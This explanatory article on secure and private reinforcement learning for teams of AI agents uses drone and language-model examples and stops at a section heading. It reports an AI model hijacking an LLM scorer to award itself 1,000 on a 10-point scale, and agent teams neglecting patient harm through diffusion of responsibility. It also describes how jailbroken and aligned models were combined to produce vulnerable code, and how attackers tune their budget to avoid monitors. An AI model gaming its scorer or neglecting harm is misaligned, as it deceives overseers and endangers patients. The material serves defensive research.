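# Secure and private reinforcement learning for groups of interacting AI agents

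## Reinforcement learning in groups of agents, and what robust, secure and private mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers use the method to control robots, vehicles and power grids, and AI companies use it to train language models for tasks that take many steps. These programs increasingly work in groups, where a fault or an intruder in one can disrupt the whole group. Research on secure and private reinforcement learning for groups studies how to train agents that keep doing their job when somebody tampers with the group, and that do not leak information. It draws on game theory, computer security and the statistics of privacy. Most of its guarantees come from the simpler case of one learner in a fixed environment.

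### From one drone to four

In a courier firm with four delivery drones, each drone is an agent, something that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action, such as climbing, turning or landing. After each step the drone receives a reward, a number on a scale the firm has chosen, say +10 for a parcel delivered and −1 for every minute in the air. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one round of deliveries, so a round with three parcels and twelve minutes of flight returns 18. The trajectory is the record of every observation, action and reward in that round. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying one that comes k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ just below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Training repeats this loop of observation, action and reward over many episodes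 and makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe the loop in a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning.

The standard model for the four drones is the Markov game. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward for each agent. The firm's drones share one reward, which makes the game cooperative. Each drone observes only part of the state. It knows what its own camera and battery gauge show but not where the other three are, so a good policy has to use the history of what the drone has seen. In an example from *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024), four agents with four actions each, five possible observations and a ten-step history have about 10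 to the power of 23.5 million possible joint policies. That is too many to search, so training samples trajectories and gradually improves the policies. Amato knows of no algorithm that is sure to reach the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state.

A more modest target is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Suppose two drones often meet in a gap between towers. Both keeping right is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, and so is both keeping left. Yet a drone trained under one convention will collide with a drone trained under the other. An equilibrium also provides limited security, because it removes the incentive to deviate for a higher score but does not protect against a drone whose new controller is willing to accept a lower one.

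The drones also make learning harder for each other, because each drone's environment changes as the others learn. This is called non-stationarity. Suppose the gap is worth +10 to a drone that finds it empty and −10 to one that meets a colleague there, while the detour is always worth +2. If the second drone uses the gap one time in five, the first can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 from the gap, and learns to prefer it. But if the second drone learns to use the gap four times in five, the expected value for the first falls to −6, and its earlier experience becomes misleading. Amato explains that if its teammates' policies stayed fixed, a drone could treat them as part of the environment and face an ordinary single-agent problem. When they learn, the simplest method, in which each agent separately estimates the value of its own actions, may never settle. An attacker who adapts deliberately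 creates the same problem for the defenders.

### Training together, flying apart

The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, a second network called a critic receives the whole state and every drone's action, and estimates how good the joint action was. Each drone's policy still receives only local observations, and the algorithm uses the critic's estimate to decide which of that drone's actions to reinforce. Drone i draws its action from π_i(a_i | h_i), where h_i is its own history, while the critic computes Q(s, a_1, …, a_4) from the state s and all four actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a design principle that covers many algorithms, all of which stop using the critic once the drones fly. Because the critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs, it can account for part of what would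 otherwise appear to each drone as a shifting environment. The drawback is that everybody's data must be collected in one place. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that such central infrastructure may be infeasible where privacy is critical.

The same framework applies to language-model agents. Suppose the firm also uses one software agent to read customers' emails, another to book delivery slots and a third to handle refunds. Each agent's observation is its prompt, and its action is a complete response. The team shares a reward, and the episode ends at a limit on turns. Amato describes this formulation and MAGRPO, a training method based on it. Among the works covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), MAGRPO is the earliest to systematically treat language-model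 collaboration as cooperative multi-agent learning.

The algorithm runs the same task several times and compares each run with its group. For a single agent, *ECOD* (2026) gives the advantage of run k as (R_k − R̄)/(σ_R + δ), where R_k is the run's return, R̄ and σ_R are the group's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Four runs with returns 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two successes get about +1 and the two failures about −1. Training then makes the words of the successful responses more likely and those of the failures less likely, with a clipping term that discourages large changes. The advantage depends only on the returns, not on why a run succeeded, so if a planted message from a teammate happened to raise the reward, the responses that obeyed it would also be reinforced. One study in *Reinforcement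 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found the single-agent rule unstable when several agents train together, and restored convergence by normalising the advantages separately for each agent.

### Robust, secure and private

Robustness is how well a team performs under disturbances such as gusts, a worn rotor or a camera that drops frames. Security concerns disturbances that an adversary causes. Privacy concerns what an observer can infer, such as who ordered medicine and when they are at home. A team can have any one of these properties without the others.

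A system can be robust without being secure. Each flight has a hundred sensor readings, and only the one at touchdown is critical. A fault that corrupts one reading in a hundred at random endangers about one flight in a hundred, which the firm may accept. An attacker who can corrupt one reading per flight causes the same average amount of disturbance but picks the touchdown reading every time. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes deliberate disturbances of this kind. Some of its attacks alter an observation to shift the agent's choice of action as far as possible, and others train a policy to alter observations, against one agent or against all.

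It is just as easy to build a system that is secure but not private. If every drone broadcasts its position, cargo and destination, the others can catch one that lies about where it is, but anybody with a receiver can list who ordered what. Switching the broadcasts off better protects customers' addresses but makes the lying drone harder to catch. Amato cites a theoretical result that agents do best by sharing all their observations at every step when communication is instant, free and noiseless. That result applies to a team with no malicious agents and no information to keep private.

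The liar in this example is a compromised agent, meaning a group member that an attacker controls or that behaves arbitrarily while appearing to work. The term in older literature is "Byzantine". Its teammates may be unable to tell which member is compromised. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), the attacker can overwrite a compromised agent's action at any stage, and the learner observes neither which agent is compromised nor what action that agent actually took.

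How bad this can get depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change, and what it wants. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a research agenda, notes that when an attacker holds several nodes of a network, security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which all of those nodes collude under one powerful adversary. It suggests that groups of AI agents may call for the same assumption, although their coalition can also grow as its members win over or attack other agents. A team's security value is the highest return it can guarantee against every attack its threat model allows.

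### Where an attacker can get in

The table covers the firm's agents from the first training run to daily service. "Shared updates" are the changes to a neural network that drones send to one another or to a server when they learn together without pooling their raw trajectories.

| Point of attack | Tampering | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and training data | Flip the reward for a safe landing from +1 to −1 | Whose deliveries the trajectories record |
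| Shared updates | Send a false update that drags the common policy off course | Traces of the local data behind an update |
| Observations | Spoof the satellite positioning or fake an obstacle | Homes and people in the camera images |
| Messages | Report a clear route as blocked | Addresses and schedules in transit |
| Actions | Replace "go straight" with "turn right" | A drone's goal, from its flight path |
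| Released policy | Probe a copy for inputs that make it fail | Features of the training data or the training environment |
| Conversation | Hide an instruction in an email that a software agent reads | A customer's details, passed to an agent that has no need of them |

The flipped reward and the forced turn come from a driving example in Lei and colleagues, who sort attacks by the part of the learning loop they hit. That scheme works well for one car, but in a group the parts overlap. A message is an action for the agent that sends it and an observation for the agents that receive it, so one compromised drone controls some of its teammates' inputs without breaking into any of them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give a physical example, in which one compromised robot feeds false sensor data into a map that the whole fleet uses.

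The problems in the right-hand column can occur without an attacker. Suppose an agent with access to sensitive records writes a summary, and an agent with fewer permissions reads it. Both follow their own access rules, but the summary contains enough information to reconstruct data the second agent should not see. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe this failure as common, and as hard to detect because no raw record is shared. Two ideas are relevant to such leaks. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Contextual integrity is the view that a disclosure is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given.

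### Safe agents, unsafe group

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that the firm cannot secure its fleet just by securing each agent separately: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." They trace the problem to the different private information that agents hold, to networks that amplify small disturbances, to abilities or aims that only the group has, and to shared state, which lets agents coordinate and gives attackers a way in. They add that hidden coordination may look exactly like ordinary traffic, even to an overseer who reads every message.

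In their clearest case with an attacker, the researchers combined Claude 3 Opus, a skilled language model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model that accepted them because its safeguards had been broken. Either model alone produced the requested vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. The rate was 43% when the researchers sent the hard but innocent-looking parts of the work to Claude 3 Opus and the rest to the Llama 2 model. The Llama 2 model was "individually safe" only in a loose sense, since it was harmless mainly because it lacked skill, but testing each model alone would still have missed the danger.

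Groups of agents can cause harm without an attacker. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coder agents, all running the same model, build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They asked the team to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient at the study's prices. The result therefore shows which goal the agents failed to meet. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Capability does not explain the pattern, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of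 the five models on another task. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked the whole system less often, and when they found harm, they were more likely to leave it to somebody else.

That study covers cooperative agents from one developer. Giving the teams a named safety lead and a written safety specification brought them back to roughly single-agent behaviour. A group's structure can also do damage. According to the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), changing only the order in which agents speak produces large swings in the outcome, even when every agent has the same instructions to be fair.

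The most general form of the claim comes from computability theory. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, conclude that agents with individual proofs of safety can still behave unsafely as a group. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with general computing tools, whether it will run a dangerous program. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, though still intractable in general. These worst-case results about all possible agents rule out a universal certificate, but they still allow guarantees about a particular team under a particular threat model, which are the goal of most work on training.

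If individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, the group itself has to be tested. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, security tests of leading models covered only individual systems, which they called clearly insufficient. The threat models behind those tests cover malicious human users but not other agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues called for tests of whether agents can jointly get past safeguards that stop each one alone, whether cooperation survives a malicious member under different network layouts, whether agents can manipulate one another or extract information, and whether an attack can spread from agent to agent.

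A small experiment in the report shows that the usual set-up, with only a human in the loop, can miss attempts to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, then asked it for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model never tried to cheat when the prompt named a human as the scorer. When the prompt named another language model, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10.

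Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why such testing is hard. It has the same problems as evaluating a single model, including test questions that leak into training data and test tasks that don't resemble real use closely enough. Researchers are also still working out which chains of events to test for. And developers whose agents will interact in real use may need to test them together, which they have reason to avoid because of commercial secrecy.

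## Deciding which attacks the group must withstand

No team can prepare for every attack, and preparation has drawbacks even when no attack comes. Designers therefore must choose a threat model before training. They decide how many agents an attacker may control, whether the team knows which ones, what the attacker sees before it acts, how often it can act, and whether the defence should improve the worst outcome or the average one. These choices concern attackers who interfere while the team is working. Corruption of stored training data raises similar questions but needs different defences.

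An example with two of the courier firm's drones shows what the group gives up with each choice. Each drone can do A or B. Agent 1 picks the row, agent 2 picks the column, and the entry is the return they share.

| | Agent 2 does A | Agent 2 does B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 does B | 5 | 6 |

With no attacker, the best plan is (A, A), which earns 10. An attacker who takes over agent 2 can switch it to B, which cuts the return to 0. Row B earns less than (A, A) but is safer, because the return stays between 5 and 6 whatever agent 2 does.

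### How many agents, and which ones

A useful threat model has to assume that at least one agent is honest. If the attacker controls both drones, it can choose (A, B) whatever the team planned, and the security value is 0.

Suppose instead that the attacker controls only agent 2, that the team knows this, and that the attacker sees the plan before it acts. Row A guarantees 0, the smaller of 10 and 0. Row B guarantees 5, the smaller of 5 and 6. The security value is the larger of these guarantees, 5. If the takeover is only a possibility, the firm should still tell agent 2 to do B, because when there is no attack (B, B) earns 6 and (B, A) earns 5.

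Suppose the attacker may control either agent and the team doesn't know which. The plan (B, B) fails because an attacker controlling agent 1 can switch it to A and reduce the return to 0. Only (B, A) still guarantees 5, because a hijacked agent 2 could change the return only to 6, and a hijacked agent 1 only to 10. The guarantee stays at 5, but not knowing which agent might be hijacked lowers the team's return without an attack from 6 to 5.

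Researchers who test a team also have to choose which agents to attack. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects a fixed number m of agents at random and lets the attacker alter their observations. Random selection keeps a convenient choice of victims from inflating the damage, which makes it fair for comparing attacks, but the result is an average over victims. For the plan (A, A), the attacker can force a return of 5 through agent 1 and 0 through agent 2, so random selection gives an average of 2.5, while the guaranteed return is 0.

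When the agents are language models, those that make honest mistakes also count towards the number of faulty agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) groups them with saboteurs, because their teammates cannot tell a hallucination from a lie, and limits how many agents of either kind any reliable agent may have as neighbours.

Some guarantees depend heavily on that limit. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study a manager agent that sends the same subtask to m agents, of which at most f are malicious, and keeps the answer most similar to enough of the others. If honest answers lie within a small distance ε of the correct one, the chosen answer lies within C²ε of it with high probability, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)). For ten agents, C² is about 10 when f is 2 and 25 when f is 4. When f is 5, the denominator is negative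 and the guarantee no longer holds. The rule held attack success close to zero in the experiments, but the researchers had set f to 2, the actual number of malicious agents among the ten.

The number of compromised agents the group must withstand may also change during an episode. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical fault tolerance assumes a fixed, known number of compromised agents, whereas an infectious prompt can compromise more agents while the team works.

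### What the attacker sees

Agent 1 gains nothing by randomising if the attacker sees the plan. If agent 1 does A with probability p, the attacker answers every A with B and every B with A. The team's expected payoff is then 0 × p + 5(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.

An attacker that has to commit without seeing the plan is weaker. If it makes agent 2 do A, the team expects 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. If it makes agent 2 do B, the team expects 0 × p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 6p. The team is guaranteed the smaller of these, which is largest when the two are equal. Setting 5 + 5p = 6 − 6p gives p = 1/11 and a guarantee of 60/11, or about 5.45.

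The extra 0.45 depends on the attacker not seeing the plan. If the attacker can see it, the same randomised policy guarantees only 10/11 × 5, about 4.55, which is worse than always doing B. The firm could also easily reveal the plan by accident. On a quiet day, it would like agent 2 to match agent 1's random choice. The team would then play (A, A) one time in eleven and (B, B) otherwise, earning about 6.36 instead of the 5.45 it earns without matching. But matching requires an instruction to agent 2, and an attacker who reads that instruction knows the plan.

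Hiding information from an attacker gives limited protection. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that controls two agents in a group of ten, varying whether it knew the honest agents' answers, the manager's rule for combining answers, and the manager's underlying model. When the attacker knew all three, its success rate reached 100% against some existing rules. When it knew none of them, on news tasks where the manager summarises the answers, it still made the final answer wrong in 61% of cases and obtained the specific false answer it wanted in 49%. To make up for the missing information, it built its own copy of the team, with stand-in answers and a rotating set of guesses about the rule, and refined its messages by testing them on the copy.

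The situation is similar for small control policies. Most published attacks assume that the attacker can access the victims' policies or train imitations of them. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) assumes neither. Its attackers saw only the agents' observations, or nothing at all, and still disrupted cooperation across 22 environments by making teammates perceive the same situation differently.

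### Attackers with a budget

Few real attackers can interfere at every moment. The simplest way to model this is to cap the number of times an attacker can interfere. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the attacker to a fixed total number of changes to the agents' actions.

Suppose the two drones play ten rounds, and an attacker who sees the plan overwrites agent 2's action in k of them. A team that always plans (A, A) earns 10(10 − k). A team that always plans (B, B) earns 6(10 − k) + 5k = 60 − k. With two attacks the totals are 80 and 58, and with five they are 50 and 55. The totals are equal at k = 40/9, so (A, A) earns more with up to four attacks and (B, B) earns more with five or more. This example makes the budget model look better than it is because all ten rounds matter equally, whereas a real attacker would save its changes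 for critical moments such as touchdown.

The other common budget is the probability that the adversary, rather than the agent, takes the action at each step. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) uses this probability, α, to model abrupt disturbances such as a sudden push. It models constant disturbances, such as a robot that is heavier than expected, by adding a bounded perturbation to every action. In the abrupt version, some fixed, non-random policy is always optimal, because the agent and the adversary never act at the same step and so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

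In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to a hijacker who controls an agent with probability ε at each step, while the agent behaves normally the rest of the time. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that another agent, the victim, loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε and the largest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.5%. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1. Still, its dependence on γ suggests that an attacker can do more damage in long tasks.

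An attacker may also limit its own budget, ε, to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues show that a small ε keeps the states the agents visit close to normal, which makes the attack harder to spot. A smaller budget also means less damage, but a good monitor can lead the attacker to choose one.

### Worst case or average

Suppose the attacker controls agent 2 with probability q and sees the plan when it does. The plan (A, A) then earns 10(1 − q) + 0 × q = 10 − 10q on average, and the cautious plan (B, B) earns 6(1 − q) + 5q = 6 − q. The cautious plan earns more when q is greater than 4/9. At q = 0.1 the averages are 9 and 5.9, so a firm that planned for the worst case would give up about a third of its return. When nobody attacks, it would earn 6 instead of 10.

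The threshold depends on how severe the bad outcome is. If the 0 in the table stands for a late parcel, 4/9 is a sensible threshold. If it stands for a mid-air collision scored at −100 instead, the bold plan averages 10 − 110q, and the cautious plan has the higher average once q exceeds 4/109, which is less than 4%. Comparing averages also requires a defensible estimate of q. This is easier to get for hardware failures than for criminal attacks, because criminals may attack more often when they learn that the team has chosen the plan they can spoil.

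*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It gives every agent a hidden type, honest or adversarial, with a prior probability for each combination of types. It then seeks the policy that maximises the expected value over types, assuming the attacker does as much damage as it can within each type. The calculation with q is a small case of this. Ordinary cooperative training corresponds to a prior in which everybody is honest. Some earlier robust methods correspond to a prior in which everybody is hostile. Li and colleagues criticise this as too conservative because an attacker is unlikely to control every agent. In the drone game, if each drone assumes the worst of the other, agent 1 does B and agent 2 does A, and the team scores 5 on a day when it could have scored 10.

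(A, A) has the same average return whether a drone is hostile all day with probability 0.1 or loses control at a tenth of all steps. But the two cases pose different problems. A persistently hostile drone causes repeated bad outcomes, which teammates can use to update their beliefs and adapt. Belief-based training is built on this idea.

### Learning against a hidden attacker

So far the team has known the payoff table, but in deployment it usually has to learn the value of its plans while an attacker may be interfering with them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) sets out a theory of this case. At each of H stages, a central controller announces a joint action. The attacker, which controls the same agents throughout, sees the joint action before it overwrites those agents' actions. It may use any rule, including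 a random one that depends on the whole history. The controller then sees only a reward between 0 and 1 and the new state. Screening messages doesn't help, because the attacker does its damage through the executed action.

What the attacker sees changes the mathematics. Let the controller choose plan a with probability π(a), let u be the attacker's overwrite, and let G(a, u) be the expected reward now plus the value of what follows. The worst-case value of a state is then:

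- Σₐ π(a) · minᵤ G(a, u), if the attacker sees the plan;
- minᵤ Σₐ π(a) · G(a, u), if it does not.

In the first formula the minimum is inside the sum, so the attacker picks a new overwrite for each plan, and the controller can work out the worst case for each state and action separately. This structure is called (s, a)-rectangular. In the second formula the attacker must make one choice per state, whatever the controller plans there, so the problem is only s-rectangular. Sun and Wang prove that a deterministic policy depending only on the stage and the state is optimal against the attacker that sees the plan. Against the attacker that doesn't see it, the controller may have to randomise. In their example, the team scores 1 if agent 1's choice of 0 or 1 differs from the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Any fixed choice guarantees only 0, while choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected score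 of one half.

Both results assume that the attacker has no budget shared across stages. With such a budget, each overwrite used in one stage leaves one fewer for later stages. The Wolfpack model has this kind of budget, so the attacker's policy takes the number of overwrites left as an input.

The quantity that Sun and Wang want to keep small is the security regret. Write v* for the security value and W(π) for the return that policy π guarantees against the worst attack. If the team uses policy πₖ in episode k, the security regret is the sum of v* − W(πₖ) over all episodes. The controller cannot observe W(πₖ), because it sees only what happened under the attack that actually came. Let mₖ be the expected return under that attack. Then

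Σ(v* − W(πₖ)) = Σ(v* − mₖ) + Σ(mₖ − W(πₖ)).

The first sum on the right is the return regret, which measures how far actual performance fell below the security value. The second is the response gap, which measures how much milder the actual attack was than the worst one.

Suppose the attacker controls agent 2, sees every plan, and does nothing for 100 episodes while the team plans (A, A). The team earns 10 points per episode, but its plan guarantees 0, while the best possible plan guarantees 5. The return regret is 100 × (5 − 10) = −500, which looks excellent on its own. The response gap is 100 × (10 − 0) = 1,000. They add up to a security regret of 500, or 5 points per episode, the same as if the attacker had attacked in every episode.

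Sun and Wang's algorithm keeps the expected return regret to the order of H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the attacker does and without identifying the compromised agents. Here S is the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. The expected security regret is at most this amount plus the expected response gap. If the attacker always does its worst, the response gap is zero. The bound on security regret then grows with √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode. Directly adapting the closest earlier method gives a bound √S times larger, or ten times larger for a problem with 100 states.

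However, the full bound on return regret, 114H²S√(AKΛ), where Λ is a logarithmic term, has a very large constant. For the two-drone game, with one stage, one state, four joint actions and payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, it falls below the trivial limit of one unit of regret per episode only after about five million episodes. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with team size, so four drones with four actions each have 256. The theorem also assumes a decision oracle, a subroutine that finds an almost optimal mixture of policies before every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show that a computer can do this in polynomial time. The bound describes how much an algorithm could learn from the data in principle, but a firm could not run this algorithm as it stands.

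### Two worlds with the same record

Sun and Wang show that no better proof or algorithm can remove the response gap from the bound in general. Their argument uses two cases that fit the drones well.

Every day agent 1 flies a parcel either north or south. The firm knows that an attacker controls agent 2, which can jam the radio. Jamming would make agent 1 lose its parcel on one route and have no effect on the other, but the firm doesn't know which route is which. Agent 2 never jams, so every parcel arrives whichever way agent 1 flies, and even a thousand days of records can't show which route is vulnerable.

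The best guarantee is one parcel a day, which a firm that knew the safe route could achieve. A policy that flies north with probability p guarantees p parcels a day if north is safe and 1 − p if south is safe, so it falls short by 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These shortfalls add up to 1 whatever p is. Over a thousand days they total 1,000, so the expected security regret is 500 or more in at least one of the worlds. A better learning rule would not help, because the records are identical in both worlds. The return regret is zero in both, because nothing went wrong.

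Good results against the attacks a team has seen therefore don't guarantee that it can withstand the worst attack it might face. The controller can still learn to defend the team if the attacker uses its most damaging attack, or one close to it, because that behaviour reveals what the controller needs to know. But a patient attacker has good reason to hold back.

Engineers have to get the missing information from outside the service record, for instance by taking over agent 2 in a simulator. Li and colleagues prove that a worst attack exists against any team whose policies stay fixed. Because only the attacker is learning, it can search for this attack with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. The search may miss the worst attack, so the team's guaranteed return may be lower than its return against the trained attacker.

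*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models in which one member was given the worst possible answer to a survival-ranking exercise and told to sabotage the group. The teams performed only slightly worse, perhaps because discussion diluted the saboteur's view just as it diluted the views of real experts. The experiment shows that teams can withstand a saboteur that follows these instructions, but not whether they could withstand an attacker that had refined its arguments against a copy of the team.

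### Matching the model to the attacker

A worst-case model is reasonable when the attacker can study the team and adapt, when a single successful attack is intolerable, or when nobody can credibly estimate q. A probabilistic model suits gusts, hardware faults and other events whose rate doesn't depend on the team's policy. A budget makes sense when something physical enforces it, such as the time an intruder has before the firm notices and revokes access. A budget chosen only for convenience in the training code is weak evidence of what real attackers can do.

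When the threat model is too narrow, the team typically does well against the attacks it trained on and fails badly under others. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that several defences looked strong during training but failed against worst-case attackers at test time. For one of them, the likely reason was that its training attacker had never become very good. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the performance of earlier robust methods dropping sharply under a new attack on the coordination between agents. Its proposed defence also held up against other known attacks on observations and actions, but a new attack could reveal weaknesses in that defence too. Liu and colleagues note that retraining against one strong opponent can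 even make matters worse, because the policy overfits to that opponent and performs worse against others.

A threat model that is too broad makes the team more cautious than it needs to be. On one map of the video game StarCraft II, *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) varied how large a change in the environment the team prepared for. Preparing for large changes made the team overly conservative and hurt its performance. Preparing for small changes improved performance when the environment changed, and in several cases robust training helped even in the original environment. Tessler and colleagues also saw single simulated robots perform better without disturbances after being trained to expect them.

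## Training a team to withstand a compromised member

Once the firm has chosen a threat model, it can train its drones against the attacks the model allows. Research on this mostly uses small policies in simulated tasks, such as catching prey on a grid, winning a skirmish in a video game or gathering robots at one spot. In simulation, researchers can train a new attacker against every trained team, which would be slow and dangerous with real aircraft.

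### What one member can do

An adversarial policy is a policy that an attacker trains to make other agents fail, using only moves that any agent could make. The attacker doesn't tamper with the victims' cameras or networks. It moves its own agent, and the victims respond badly because they saw nothing like that movement in training. In a much-cited early demonstration from 2020, Gleave and colleagues found that such policies can defeat agents that learned by self-play, as summarized in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026).

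In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues applied the idea to teammates instead of opponents. They took over one agent in each of three simulated tasks while the others kept their trained policies. Under the most damaging attack, team reward fell by 33% when three agents had to cover three landmarks, by 86.6% when two agents had to hide a target from an opponent, and by 89.6% when three marines fought three others in StarCraft II. The marines normally won 95.5% of their battles. Interfering with one of them in a quarter of the time steps cut that to between 13.5% and 53%, depending on the attack method. Attackers who had to infer the team's behaviour by watching it did roughly as much harm as attackers with full access.

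Part of this loss comes from missing labour. Two marines would probably lose to three even if their compromised teammate stood still, but the study did not test this. In the landmark task, an agent that behaved randomly throughout lowered the average number of occupied landmarks from 1.61 to 0.50, and the most sophisticated attack lowered it to 0.49. The replays are better evidence of sabotage. In one, the compromised agent left its landmark just as a teammate was arriving at another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks. Later experiments separate sabotage from missing labour by giving the team a spare member. Li and colleagues, for example, pit four marines against three, so that three honest ones remain after the takeover and the battle is still winnable.

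### The training loop

Adversarial training brings the attacker into the training itself. The team looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of { V(π) + E_φ [ min over α of V(π, α, φ) ] }.

Here V(π) is the expected return without an attack, φ records which agents are compromised, α is the attacker's policy, and E_φ is an average over the possible sets of victims. The inner minimum represents an attacker that does its worst in each case. This is the version in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*; some methods leave out the first term and so give no separate weight to ordinary days. In practice the search runs as a loop:

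1. Train the team in the ordinary way until it can do the task.
2. At the start of an episode, draw the compromised agent at random and don't tell the others.
3. Play the episode. The attacker's policy picks the compromised agent's actions, and the team's policies pick the rest.
4. Update the attacker. Its reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed.
5. Update the honest agents to raise the return under this attack, ignoring the actions that the attacker chose.
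6. Repeat from step 2, with some episodes that have no attacker.
7. Freeze the team, train a new attacker against it from scratch, and report the return under that attacker.

The relative speed of steps 4 and 5 matters. If the team changes quickly, the attacker is always learning to exploit an outdated policy, and the inner minimization never gets close to the minimum. Li and colleagues therefore let the attacker learn much faster than the team, so that it nearly finds its best attack before the team's policy changes much. They prove that this two-speed scheme converges with probability 1 under standard assumptions about the step sizes. They leave open how many episodes it needs and whether it converges without restrictive assumptions.

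Step 7 is easy to skip and shouldn't be, because the attacker from step 4 has only ever practised against a moving target.

### Where the loop fails

The most common failure is overfitting to the training attacker. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) show this in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* for agents that send each other messages. In one of their tasks, three predators on a grid must coordinate to catch six prey. A compromised predator that learned to send misleading messages cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another. The researchers then trained a filter with a detector that picks out suspicious messages and a reconstructor that repairs them. Against that attacker, the filter steadily brought the return back towards its original level. When they froze the filter and let the attacker learn again, the return fell by about 30% and 20%, which showed that the filter had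 mostly learned to counter the attacker it was trained against.

More rounds of the loop don't necessarily help, because the attacker and the team can cycle through the same policies. Suppose the attacker in the earlier jamming example can choose which of the two routes to jam. If it jams the north, the drone learns to fly south. The attacker then learns to jam the south, the drone goes back to the north, and the cycle can repeat for as long as training continues. Each policy looks perfect when its training ends. An attacker that keeps changing can also make learning fail altogether. When Ahmed's attacker kept pace with the team, the policies lost almost all their randomness within a few iterations and stopped exploring.

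Excess caution comes instead from assuming that every teammate is hostile. Some methods make this assumption because there are too many combinations of compromised agents to train against. A team of ten has 1,023, and training can't visit each often enough to produce a strong attacker for it. In the earlier payoff table, the same assumption halved the two drones' return.

Training for robustness can also make agents distrust honest teammates. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports that, in StarCraft tests of several earlier robust methods, the compromised marine rarely misled the others, but they also stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, and they lost. They may have learned not to rely on any teammate. Excluding any member that behaves oddly is no better, because an honest agent may deviate when it has a limited view or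 a poor connection, as Liu, McCalmon and colleagues point out.

### A population of attackers

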